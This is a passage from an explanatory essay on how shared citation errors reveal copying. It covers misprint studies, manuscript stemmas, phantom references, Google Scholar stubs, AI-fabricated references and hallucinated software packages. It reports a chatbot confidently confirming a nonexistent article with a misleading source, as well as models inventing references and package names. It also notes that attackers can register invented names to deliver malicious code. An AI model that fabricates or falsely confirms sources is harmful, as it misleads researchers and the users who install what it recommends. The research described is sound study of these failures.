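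Occam's razor doesn't help them much here, because the blogger describes an ordinary habit. People have also copied errors from texts they must have read. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on the University of Groningen blog Mindwise, traces a mistake in a 1986 questionnaire about statistics. The questionnaire describes an experiment with two groups of 20 people and gives the degrees of freedom as 18 instead of 38. Four later publications on how researchers misunderstand statistics reprinted the scenario almost word for word, including the 18. The researchers who reprinted it evidently knew the text well enough to use it but still missed the error.

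Other evidence suggests that shallow reading is common. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports that 54% of citations had little or no influence on the authors who made them. But citations of the most highly cited papers were two to three times likelier to reflect substantial influence, so shallow reading is perhaps less common for the papers that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. Their method works only for highly cited papers, because others don't collect enough misprints to count. R is therefore better understood as the chance that someone took the details from the original or another trusted source, whether or not they had read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury give roughly this definition in a footnote, but their title, which tells scientists to read before they cite, implies that people who copied the details hadn't read the paper.

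People also copy references from their own earlier papers, and they may well have read the cited work years before. When Simkin and Roychowdhury counted a misprint only once if it recurred in papers with an author in common, T fell from 196 to 157 and D/T rose to 0.29.

### Did the database make the misprints?

A more basic objection is that some of the misprints might not be in the papers themselves. Johannes Stegmann, who worked at a medical library in Berlin, looked up five of the papers that the database listed as citing page 118. Two contained the misprint, but the other three correctly cited page 1181.

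Eugene Garfield, who founded ISI and created its Science Citation Index, described how the index could lead a researcher to mistake one misprint for dozens of copied ones. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a discussion on the SIGMETRICS mailing list (Garfield, 2007), he explained that the index groups variants of a reference under one heading. If the heading contains an error, every paper in the group appears to have made that error. Garfield wrote that the only way to find out whether they had was to check the citing papers themselves.

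Simkin and Roychowdhury had by then checked 88 of their misprinted citations against the citing papers. In 72 cases the paper contained the misprint as the database gave it, and in the other 16, or 18%, the citation was correct. They considered this error rate tolerable. But if the database had the same error rate for page 118, the chance of three or more errors among Stegmann's five papers would be only about 4%. The database may therefore account for a larger share of this misprint's occurrences than of the others'.

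Suppose the database produced all 78 instances of page 118. Excluding them would leave 118 misprinted citations with 44 distinct misprints, and D/T would rise to 0.37. Most of the remaining misprinted citations would still repeat a misprint found in another, so the database could have distorted the estimate considerably without causing most of the repetition.

In the same discussion as Garfield, Quentin Burrell, of the Isle of Man International Business School, complained of "elementary, yet crucial, arithmetic mistakes" in the original work. He did not say what they were, though the chance of 1 in 10,000 would fit that description. He also objected that copying is only one possible explanation of the data. That is a fair criticism of the model, since a good fit can't rule out every alternative, but the 72 verified misprints still need an explanation.

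### Only errors reveal copying

The 4,105 correct citations all agree, but this doesn't show who copied. Someone who consulted the original and someone who copied a correct reference would both write page 1181.

Suppose we want to know whether paper B's author copied a reference from paper A or took it from the original. If we assume that copying is exact, a copied reference is certain to match the one in A. To favor coincidence as an explanation, suppose also that all 196 misprints were independent slips, so that people who use the original make a mistake 4.6% of the time.

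| What A and B both have | Chance of B having it without copying | Effect on the odds that B copied A |
|---|---|---|
| The correct reference | 95.4% | multiplied by 1.05 |
| A misprint that makes up 1 in 50 slips | 0.09% | multiplied by about 1,100 |
| Page 118, if all 78 cases were independent slips | 1.8% | multiplied by about 55 |

A matching misprint is strong evidence of copying even on the assumption most favourable to coincidence, while a matching correct reference is almost no evidence. We would still have to consider how many other papers B's author might have copied from. Independent errors rarely match, which is why agreement among Lewis's witnesses was persuasive. For the same reason, once we know that a shared answer is false, the agreement is good evidence of a common source.

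The absence of shared errors is much weaker evidence of independence, because someone who carefully copies a correct reference leaves no trace of having copied it.

### Family trees of manuscripts

Textual scholars worked out this asymmetry long before citation databases existed. For many ancient and medieval works, the author's manuscript is lost and only later copies survive, each with its own mistakes. To reconstruct the original text, scholars first work out which copies descend from which and draw a family tree called a stemma. People often name the approach after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), although many scholars contributed to it from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth.

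Paolo Chiesa explains the reasoning in a chapter of Roelli (2020), *Handbook of Stemmatology*. If several manuscripts have the same correct reading, their copyists may all have transcribed it accurately and independently. If they share a mistake, one copyist probably made it and the others inherited it. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example in which the sense of a Latin sentence requires *omnia* ("all things"). One manuscript has it, but two others have *divina* ("divine things"). The shared error suggests that these two are related, but it doesn't show that either is a copy of the other. If each also has mistakes that the other lacks, they more likely descend from a lost manuscript that already contained *divina*.

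Once scholars have a family tree of the manuscripts, they use it to weigh readings instead of simply following the majority. If three surviving manuscripts descend from one lost copy and a fourth descends from another, the three count as one witness, and a reading they share carries no more weight than a different reading in the fourth.

According to Roelli's handbook, a shared mistake must meet two requirements to be useful for drawing a family tree. It must be hard to make twice independently, which excludes slips such as skipping a name in a list of similar names. It must also be hard to correct, because a later copyist who fixes the mistake removes the evidence of descent. Page 118 does badly on both, since losing a final digit is easy and anyone who looks for the paper on that page will discover the mistake.

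### A wrong volume and a wrong page

Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, found stranger errors in citations of the two most cited scientific papers, a 1951 article by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring protein and a 1970 article by Ulrich Laemmli on the proteins of a virus. They looked for references with both the volume and the first page wrong. Lowry's article starts on page 265 of volume 193, but 17 papers place it on page 1331 of volume 243. Those numbers are so different from the correct ones that 17 people are very unlikely to have arrived at them separately. The first person may have copied them from another entry in the same reference list, as Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest for some page errors in their own data.

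The double errors also give a more consistent picture than the simple ones, as these ratios, calculated from Liang and Zhong's counts, show:

| Errors in citations of | Only volume or page wrong: total | Distinct | D/T | Both wrong: total | Distinct | D/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowry, 1951 | 1,013 | 279 | 0.28 | 665 | 370 | 0.56 |
| Laemmli, 1970 | 16,159 | 334 | 0.02 | 463 | 225 | 0.49 |

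For Laemmli's article, the ratio for all errors is 0.03. The copying model predicts about 0.08 even if nobody consulted the original, so something else must have increased the repetition, perhaps an error that is especially easy to make, the database's grouping of references, or an early misprint that happened to spread widely. The ratios for the double errors are much closer to each other, and these errors are the hardest to repeat by accident. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that about half of citers consulted the original, more than twice the 18% that Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated. This difference is a good reason not to treat any single value of D/T as a measurement of how many people copy, but the repeated double errors are strong evidence that many do.

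To trace how the errors spread, Liang and Zhong then checked whether papers with the same double error cited one another and whether they shared an author. In eight of the ten largest groups for Lowry's article, at least one paper cited another with the same error, which suggests direct copying. In the group with volume 243 and page 1331, no paper cited another. Their "educated guess" is that some authors copied the reference from the earliest paper without citing that paper. They also state that if two papers share a double error, one must have copied from the other. The manuscript scholars' caution applies here, because both could have copied from a third paper or from a faulty database entry.

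Thirteen papers published between 1999 and 2007 wrongly place Lowry's article in volume 261, on page 6300. None of them cites another, but all thirteen have at least one author in common, who apparently made the mistake once and kept reusing the reference.

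## An article nobody wrote, with 43 citations

Page 118 cites a real paper, but "Education governance and datafication" doesn't exist. Google Scholar has nevertheless listed it with 43 citations.

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, came across the title in a manuscript submitted to a journal. The manuscript credited the article to one of that journal's editors. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching the web for the title and finding it credited instead to himself and Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal, *Education and Information Technologies* (2022, volume 27, pages 3515–3531). The two have published together, but they did not write this article and have not written for that journal.

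Someone who copies a reference may drop a digit but rarely replaces the authors and the journal, so the different versions suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this nonexistent article. The study argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Several people who asked chatbots about the subject could have received the same title with different details, without seeing one another's papers.

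Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, looked into the 43 citations after seeing a post about them on Bluesky. He reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021. ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so he thinks people probably produced the early citations by misremembering a paper or merging two real ones. But he notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources and that even their publication dates may be wrong.

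The reference's date is another reason for doubt, because a paper published in 2019 can't have cited an article dated 2022. If the early dates are right, those papers must have cited some other version, perhaps a distorted reference to one of Williamson and Piattoeva's real works from 2019 and 2020. Google Scholar could then have grouped that reference with the fabricated one. The early dates alone don't show that anyone had invented this article before chatbots were in common use.

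### How Google Scholar lists a work it has never seen

Citation index software extracts the reference list entries from a collection of documents, tries to match each entry to a document in the collection, and adds up the matches to produce citation counts. Matching is difficult because people abbreviate journal titles, misspell names and leave out details.

When a reference matches no indexed document, Google Scholar often creates a stub record instead of ignoring it. A stub is a database entry made from other papers' reference lists, without the document itself. Google Scholar labels these records "[CITATION]" in its search results. A stub has no abstract and usually no link, but it has a citation count, which rises whenever another paper includes the reference.

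Stubs have a legitimate use, because many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google Scholar doesn't index. Tay has stubs for some of his own blog posts, which academics have cited. He suspects that a reference must appear in several papers before Google Scholar creates a stub, though he doesn't know the threshold. If he is right, a fabricated reference gets a stub because several papers agree on it, and the stub then makes further agreement more likely. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's copying model, people find a reference in an earlier paper. A stub gives them a second place to find it, with a citation count that makes it look established. For a stub, that count shows only how many papers contain the reference, so a count of 43 doesn't show that anyone who cited the article had seen it.

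A phantom's details can also spread beyond Google Scholar. Some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library. For a phantom, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record and let the reader request a copy. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, appear not to create stubs, but Tay warns that loose matching could still attach a phantom to a real paper with a similar title.

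A stub without a document isn't proof of fabrication either. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect malicious changes to computer hardware. It appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the citations come from a consistent group of researchers. Xu and colleagues classify it as a ghost, but suspect that the researchers may have been citing an internal or restricted document.

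### A chatbot confirms the article

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, to find the article. It searched the web, confidently answered that the article existed, and gave a page from another journal as its source. That page's only connection with the article was a citation to it. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found the Bluesky post, but its conclusion varied with the wording of the question.

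A page that cites the article is almost no evidence that the article exists, because once a reference is in circulation, such pages appear whether or not the article is real. Searching for the exact title is also misleading. If nobody wrote the article, it has no publisher's page, and nearly every page with the title is one that cites it. The exceptions are pages reporting that the article doesn't exist, which appear only if someone has noticed.

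Tay compares this to "citogenesis", the webcomic *XKCD*'s term for a loop in which a published source repeats an error from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites that source as support. Similarly, a chatbot can lead someone to cite the phantom article in a new paper, which another chatbot can then find.

### A wrong title from a cite button

Many papers can contain the same error without any author having copied it from another paper. Xu and colleagues found an example when they checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references whose titles it couldn't match, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for them. The assistants judged 739 to be invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The share of papers with at least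 one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

The most common invalid title was "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", which appears in 16 of the papers and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. AugMix is a real technique for training image classifiers, but the paper that introduced it is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", so this is a distorted reference. Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. The site has a button that generates references, and it returned the wrong title for this paper. They say only that the button "may be the source", but it is a much better explanation than sixteen sets of authors separately inventing the same eleven words after the colon, and it doesn't require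 any of them to have seen another's reference list.

A wrong title taken from OpenReview's button doesn't suggest that the person citing the paper hadn't read it, since the button is on the page where the paper itself is available. In a survey of researchers that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their check, 72.6% said they usually get references from Google Scholar's cite button and 17.9% export them from publishers. Only 4.8% copy them from other papers, as the copying model assumes. The survey had just 94 valid responses, and Xu and colleagues did trace one wrong reference from paper to paper, so that kind of copying still happens. But 41.5% of respondents admitted to pasting reference data without checking it, and a faulty button can give the same error to everyone who uses it that way.

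### The example that authors forgot to delete

An older phantom reference began as a formatting example in the publisher Elsevier's instructions for authors. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by J. Van der Geer and two co-authors in volume 163 of a journal on science communication. The Dutch statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed it because he had a former colleague called Van de Geer, and he tried to find the article. The closest real journal had a slightly different name and started in 2002, so it could not have published a volume 163 in 2000.

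Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations of the invented article in Web of Science, a commercial citation index. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those were in Procedia, a series of conference proceedings published by Elsevier. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management who studies citation data, traced the article to a conference's submission template, which laid out a whole sample paper and included the article in its reference list. Some authors had evidently typed their own text over the template and left the example reference in place.

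Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contain the mistake, but that still produced hundreds of matching references. Most of these authors probably never noticed that they had cited the article, let alone believed it existed. Lewis's argument is about witnesses who report something, which these authors didn't do by leaving a line of the template in place.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most cited papers that Web of Science listed as citing the phantom. Eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject, three listed it without citing it in the text, and one didn't contain it, which shows that an index can add errors of its own. When Harzing repeated the search in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the total had passed 500. In six of the eight recent articles that attached the phantom to a claim, it was number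 1 in the reference list. Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references and a software bug. A leftover example at the top of the list could have the same effect without a bug if the author had already numbered the citations in the text, because the phantom would take a real source's number.

By November 2020 the phantom had 1,180 citations in Google Scholar, according to a page from Rutgers University (2020).

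| Reference | Does the work exist? | Google Scholar citations | Probable source of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Education governance and datafication" | No | 43 | Unknown; perhaps chatbots, copying and stubs together |
| AugMix with the wrong title | Yes, under another title | 220 | A website's cite button |
| "The art of writing a scientific article" | No | 1,180 | A publisher's template |

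### Counting fabrications without identifying them

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common fabricated references have become by comparing the share of references they couldn't match with the share before ChatGPT. This way, they don't have to decide whether each unmatched reference is fabricated or a real work that is hard to find. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

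Suppose 0.3% of references had no match in November 2022 and 0.7% have no match today. Carelessness, bad formatting and obscure works presumably account for 0.3% in both periods. The other 0.4 percentage points are the estimated fabrications. Out of a million references today, 7,000 would have no match and about 4,000 of those would be fabricated, but the method can't be used to identify which ones. The actual calculation is a regression that also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences people cite.

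| Archive | Excess over November 2022, in August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the rest of the year, which gave an estimated total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

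The method attributes any increase since November 2022 to language models, but other changes could contribute. For example, papers from 2025 cite many recent works, which the indexes may not yet include. Zhao and colleagues tested the estimate by drawing 100 unmatched references from each archive and asking eight students to search for them without language models. The share the students judged fabricated was broadly consistent with the estimate. Research fields with more AI-assisted writing also had more excess references, though the correlation was moderate (0.44).

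Counts of individually confirmed fabrications are far lower. Tay describes a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who also examined PubMed Central and found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% equals nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many. Much of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. Topaz and colleagues checked references with a PubMed identifier, and an invented article often won't have one.

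Zhao and colleagues also found that author names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's publication record. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and they were somewhat more likely to have male names. Fabricated references that concentrate on prominent researchers will often name the same author by chance, so a shared author is weaker evidence of copying than a shared title.

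Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

### A matching rule that the phantom would pass

When a title was missing from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for it on Google Scholar. They accepted the reference as real if they found the document, a stub with at least three citations, or the exact title in at least three records (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). "Education governance and datafication", with 43 citations, would pass easily, and so would the Van der Geer article. The count of fabrications therefore excludes those on which many papers agree.

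There are good reasons to choose it anyway. Xu and colleagues searched for their 2,530 flagged references and found that 1,301 were real academic works and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Zhao and colleagues had over a million unmatched references at this stage, far too many to check by hand. If several papers cite a title that no open index contains, it may well be an old book or an article in a language that the indexes cover badly. Zhao and colleagues preferred to underestimate the problem, but they required three mentions rather than one so that a fabricated reference couldn't pass merely because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that contained it.

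Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a similar preference. When its databases had no match, a language model with web search looked for the reference. The model could clear a reference but never label it a ghost, and people checked the references it didn't clear. This protects authors from false accusations, but Tay's experience with ChatGPT shows how such a search could clear a ghost by mistake.

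The rule probably misses more fabrications over time. Mistakes about obscure real works largely cancel when Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier rate, if they are equally common in both periods. Fabrications that pass as real don't cancel, because there were fewer of them before ChatGPT and they collect citations as they spread. Zhao and colleagues report that the increase persists under other thresholds, but these either lower the required citations to two or allow looser title matches. None is stricter, so they can't show how many widely shared fabrications the rule lets through.

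Zhao and colleagues separately counted references that match no document but appear as a stub or in at least one other paper. The share of these citation-only entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. Some are real but obscure works, though it is hard to see why those would suddenly have become more common.

### Could a model learn the phantom?

Zhao and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, worry that future models will learn fabricated references from today's papers. Tay doubts that this explains the fabricated references we already see. He argues that such errors make up a tiny fraction of the training text, "far too infrequent to reliably influence generation", though he knows of no study that has tested this.

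A model computes each token's probability from the text before it, so how often the phantom reference appears among similar passages may matter more than its share of all training text. Forty-three copies are negligible among billions of pages, but they may not be negligible among pages that cite Williamson and Piattoeva on data in schools. A model could also produce the title without having seen it, if the title is an obvious combination of the field's common words.

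Tay suggests checking whether models produce known historical ghosts more often than their frequency in the literature would predict. The three references in the table above would be useful for this because their citation counts differ so much. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) uses citation counts as a rough measure of how often a real paper appears in training text. If models learn ghosts the way they learn real papers, they should reproduce the Van der Geer reference most reliably. One hint of this is a Canadian education plan that cited non-existent works, some of them taken from style guides that present them as fictitious examples. DigiconAsia reports that educators suspect AI use, but a person could also have copied the examples.

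Both explanations predict that a model will return "Education governance and datafication", so the title alone can't distinguish them. A better test would compare models trained before and after the fabricated reference began to circulate, with web search switched off. If the older model produces the title just as often, a model doesn't need to have learned it from citations. Arbitrary details such as volume and page numbers would also help. A model might produce the title by combining common words, but it is much less likely to produce volume 27, pages 3515–3531, unless it has seen those numbers attached to this title or borrowed them from a real article.

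The cleanest experiment would train two small models on the same text, except that one model's text would also include the phantom reference a known number of times. Researchers could then raise that number until the two models' answers diverged. Tests on commercial models are getting harder to interpret, because newer training text may include the posts by Williamson and Tay, which repeat the title to explain that the article doesn't exist.

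## How a model arrives at the same invention twice

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac is a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on spotting fabricated papers. The citation from dentistry surprised him, and he didn't recognise the cited work. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (2026) that its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, a document's permanent identifier, did not lead to the preprint.

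The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices, and its authors had also used ChatGPT to look for references. One of them, Brett Duane, called this reference "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". In March the journal changed it to cite the preprint. The reference was therefore a distorted version of a real one, although anyone who looked for it in *Nature* would have found nothing. The model may have added *Nature* because citations usually name a journal, a preprint has none, and a famous journal is a likely choice to fill the gap.

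Naddaf and Quill also examine a reference that a model invented completely, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". Its supposed first author does study single-session interventions for teenagers, and the two co-authors have published with that person. The volume number fits the year, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI does not work, but it begins the way that journal's DOIs do. Each part is what a well-informed person would guess, and people guessing from the same information often guess the same thing.

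### The likeliest author, year and journal

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) describes how GPT-4.1 suggested a non-existent marketing paper on ranking customers by their past purchases. Niimi matched two of the authors' surnames to one real paper, the opening words of the title to another, and the journal to a third.

If a model fills each field with whatever is most common for the topic, its inventions should lean towards well-known people and places. Zhao and colleagues' finding that fabricated references tend to credit prominent researchers fits this, as do the studies summarised by Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*. In those studies, reference lists produced from a model's memory favoured highly cited papers, prestigious journals, recent years and short titles. In Mobini and colleagues' own experiment,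 GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 published papers, and about 6% of its suggestions had appeared after the paper that was supposed to cite them. The topic evidently influenced the choice more than the date did. But they analysed only suggestions that matched real papers, so we can only infer that the same preferences shape the invented ones.

A model can also favour certain numbers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) describe a reference in a conference paper whose archive identifier ended in 12345 and belonged to a different work. A model could easily assign a high probability to that run of digits, though a person might also have typed it as a placeholder.

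The order of the fields affects how much two samples share. In the common author–year style, the names come first, so the model generates the title from text that already contains them. Two samples that begin with the same surname are therefore more likely to continue in the same way than two that begin with different surnames, which may have nothing in common.

### Half-remembered papers

Niimi's main experiment measured how well a model recalls real papers. GPT-4.1, without web search, suggested five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

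For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely each generated reference matched the correct one. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75), and citation count is a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training text. A fitted curve passes the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores at about 90 citations, where Niimi places the start of a shift from guessing to recall.

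Niimi also reports that recall becomes nearly verbatim at about 1,250 citations. That figure is less solid, because it is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references. References to more famous papers can still be wrong. The four faulty references that Niimi compares with the correct records are to papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations.

As a paper's citations increase, models get its title and first author right before the other fields. Co-authors and journal names are mostly wrong until a paper has about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers are unreliable even for famous papers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that authors were the least accurate field in every model it tested, which is consistent with this order if most of those errors were in the co-authors.

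The accuracy of the year had no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. The model may instead have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi compares with the correct records are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. If the model copied the year, any number of samples could agree on it for a reason unrelated to the topic or the paper.

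Samples can converge on a distorted reference when the model partly remembers a real paper. It recalls nearly the same title and first author every time, and fills in the details it remembers poorly with likely guesses. It can also blend two famous papers that resemble each other. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which combines the author list of a 2020 article, the title of a 2014 paper by the same lead author, and a subtitle typical of survey articles. Niimi compares this, only as an analogy, to models of associative memory in which similar stored patterns merge.

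### Fabrications in the training text

A model may also have learned the invented reference from its training text. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It identifies at least one as an erroneous citation that a model reproduced in this way, but does not determine how many of the others have the same origin.

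The best evidence so far suggests that a model rarely invents the same reference twice. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models' responses contained a fabricated reference, but the models rarely reproduced even parts of the fabrications already in the literature.

That result may not apply to the few phantoms that hundreds of papers cite. If models learn phantoms as they learn real papers, Niimi's curve shows roughly how often a phantom must be cited before a model can recall it. "Education governance and datafication", with 43 citations, is below the curve's midpoint of 90. The Van der Geer reference, with 1,180, is close to the level at which GPT-4.1 first recalled a real paper almost perfectly. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the curve comes from one model and one research field. Most fabricated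 references, though, are cited far too rarely to approach either figure.

### Asking again for an invented software package

The most direct measurement of repeated inventions comes from software. Programmers install packages (bundles of ready-made code) by typing their names. A public registry lists every package, so a computer can check in bulk whether names exist, which is much harder for references. Invented names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register one and wait for programmers to install malicious code.

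In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package didn't exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names.

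To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues randomly selected 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times.

| Reruns that returned the invented name | Share of names |
|---|---|
| All ten | 43% |
| Two to nine | 15% |
| One | 3% |
| None | 39% |

If every name had a 50% chance of reappearing each time, only about one in a thousand would have reappeared all ten times, and equally few would never have reappeared. The names must therefore have had very different probabilities, with many almost certain to reappear and many others unlikely to.

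The shares also imply that between 46% and 57% of all reruns returned the original name. This is a high estimate of the collision probability for prompts that have already produced an invention, because an answer can recommend several packages, which gives the original name several chances to reappear.

Different models agreed much less. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, so the results show agreement between models but not repetition within a single model. All five models produced 104 of the 2,282 distinct invented names (4.6%), though not necessarily in response to the same prompt.

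Of the 104 shared inventions, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. In the older study, only 13% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. The comparison is loose, because the registries have grown and short names are more likely to resemble a real one, but it suggests that models invent the same name more easily when a similar real name influences them.

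In one example, Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the models repeatedly recommended "huggingface-cli", a slight distortion of the correct "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

Churilov proposes two reasons why models from different companies might invent the same package name. The models may have learned from the same tutorials, which often use an informal name for a package, or they may extend a real naming convention too far. These explanations are hard to separate, and Churilov doesn't claim to have separated them.

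An earlier version of Churilov's study listed 127 shared inventions, but 26 of them turned out to come from correct code. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use inside a program, and the models had agreed on those 26 because the names were correct.

### Why short names collide more often

Two samples can agree on a full package name by matching on a few tokens, but to agree on a title they have to match on many more. Suppose two samples that have matched so far always have the same chance, c, of matching on the next token. The chance that they match for n tokens is then cⁿ.

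| Chance of matching at each token | Three-token name | Twelve-token title |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 89% |

So although 43% of invented package names return in all ten reruns, we can't expect the same rate for invented titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that fabricated references mostly vary between runs, as this calculation suggests.

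The number of tokens is only a rough guide, however, because some tokens involve hardly any choice. After "Current status and", a model is very likely to continue with "future directions". A long title made of stock phrases may contain only three or four real choices, so it can recur almost as often as a short name.

### Questions with one obvious answer

The prompt can supply much of an invented title. The librarian asked how historians use lighthouse keepers' logbooks to reconstruct past fog, and her model returned "Fog and the Keeper's Log". The words "fog", "keeper" and "log" came from her question. Other models might well build a similar title from the same words without having learned of any such article.

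She could instead ask about old records of visibility at sea. If the new title used those words, the prompt would be the best explanation for the first title. If the model gave "Fog and the Keeper's Log" again, it would probably have a stronger connection to that title, perhaps from a real work with a similar name.

Some questions have many possible answers but still have an obvious one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They describe two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at temperature 1.

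Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that 0.8 is a poor similarity threshold because two answers to the same prompt resemble each other partly through their shared subject and format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains, but much less than the original figure suggests.

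Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest used a wide range of less common comparisons. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tried, so a model's tendency to repeat itself depends heavily on what it is asked.

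When a model invents a reference, one title could appear in many samples while many other titles appear only rarely. The most common title doesn't need any connection to a real document.

### Temperature and later training

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares temperature 0 with ordinary sampling across eight models. Ordinary sampling produced invented names in 24.7% of Python package recommendations. Temperature 0 reduced the rate to 19.3%, and the remaining inventions were the same on every run.

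Training can also make samples more alike, whatever the temperature. Developers first train a base model to continue all kinds of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later training usually makes the answers better and less varied.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the change in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 after the later training. For school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3. Diversity fell most on easier tasks with one dominant way to solve them.

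The examples used in training seem to matter more than the method. One version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its variety in meaning when it learned to imitate answers from just two other models. Another, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at the same stage. Versions trained only with rewards kept 93% of the base model's variety.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models of different sizes write stories and compared details such as characters' names and locations. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but post-training reversed this. Training on more examples reduced the variety further. A more capable model might therefore invent fewer references but repeat its inventions more often.

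These experiments measured stories, mathematics and other general tasks, so the effect on references is still a guess. Karouzos and colleagues also found that Olmo's wording stayed as varied, or became more varied, while the meaning narrowed. If the same is true of invented titles, later training should lead a model to paraphrase one title more often than repeat it exactly. Researchers could test this by asking the base and final versions of one model for references on the same topics and counting how often the invented references match.

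### Several searches, one bad record

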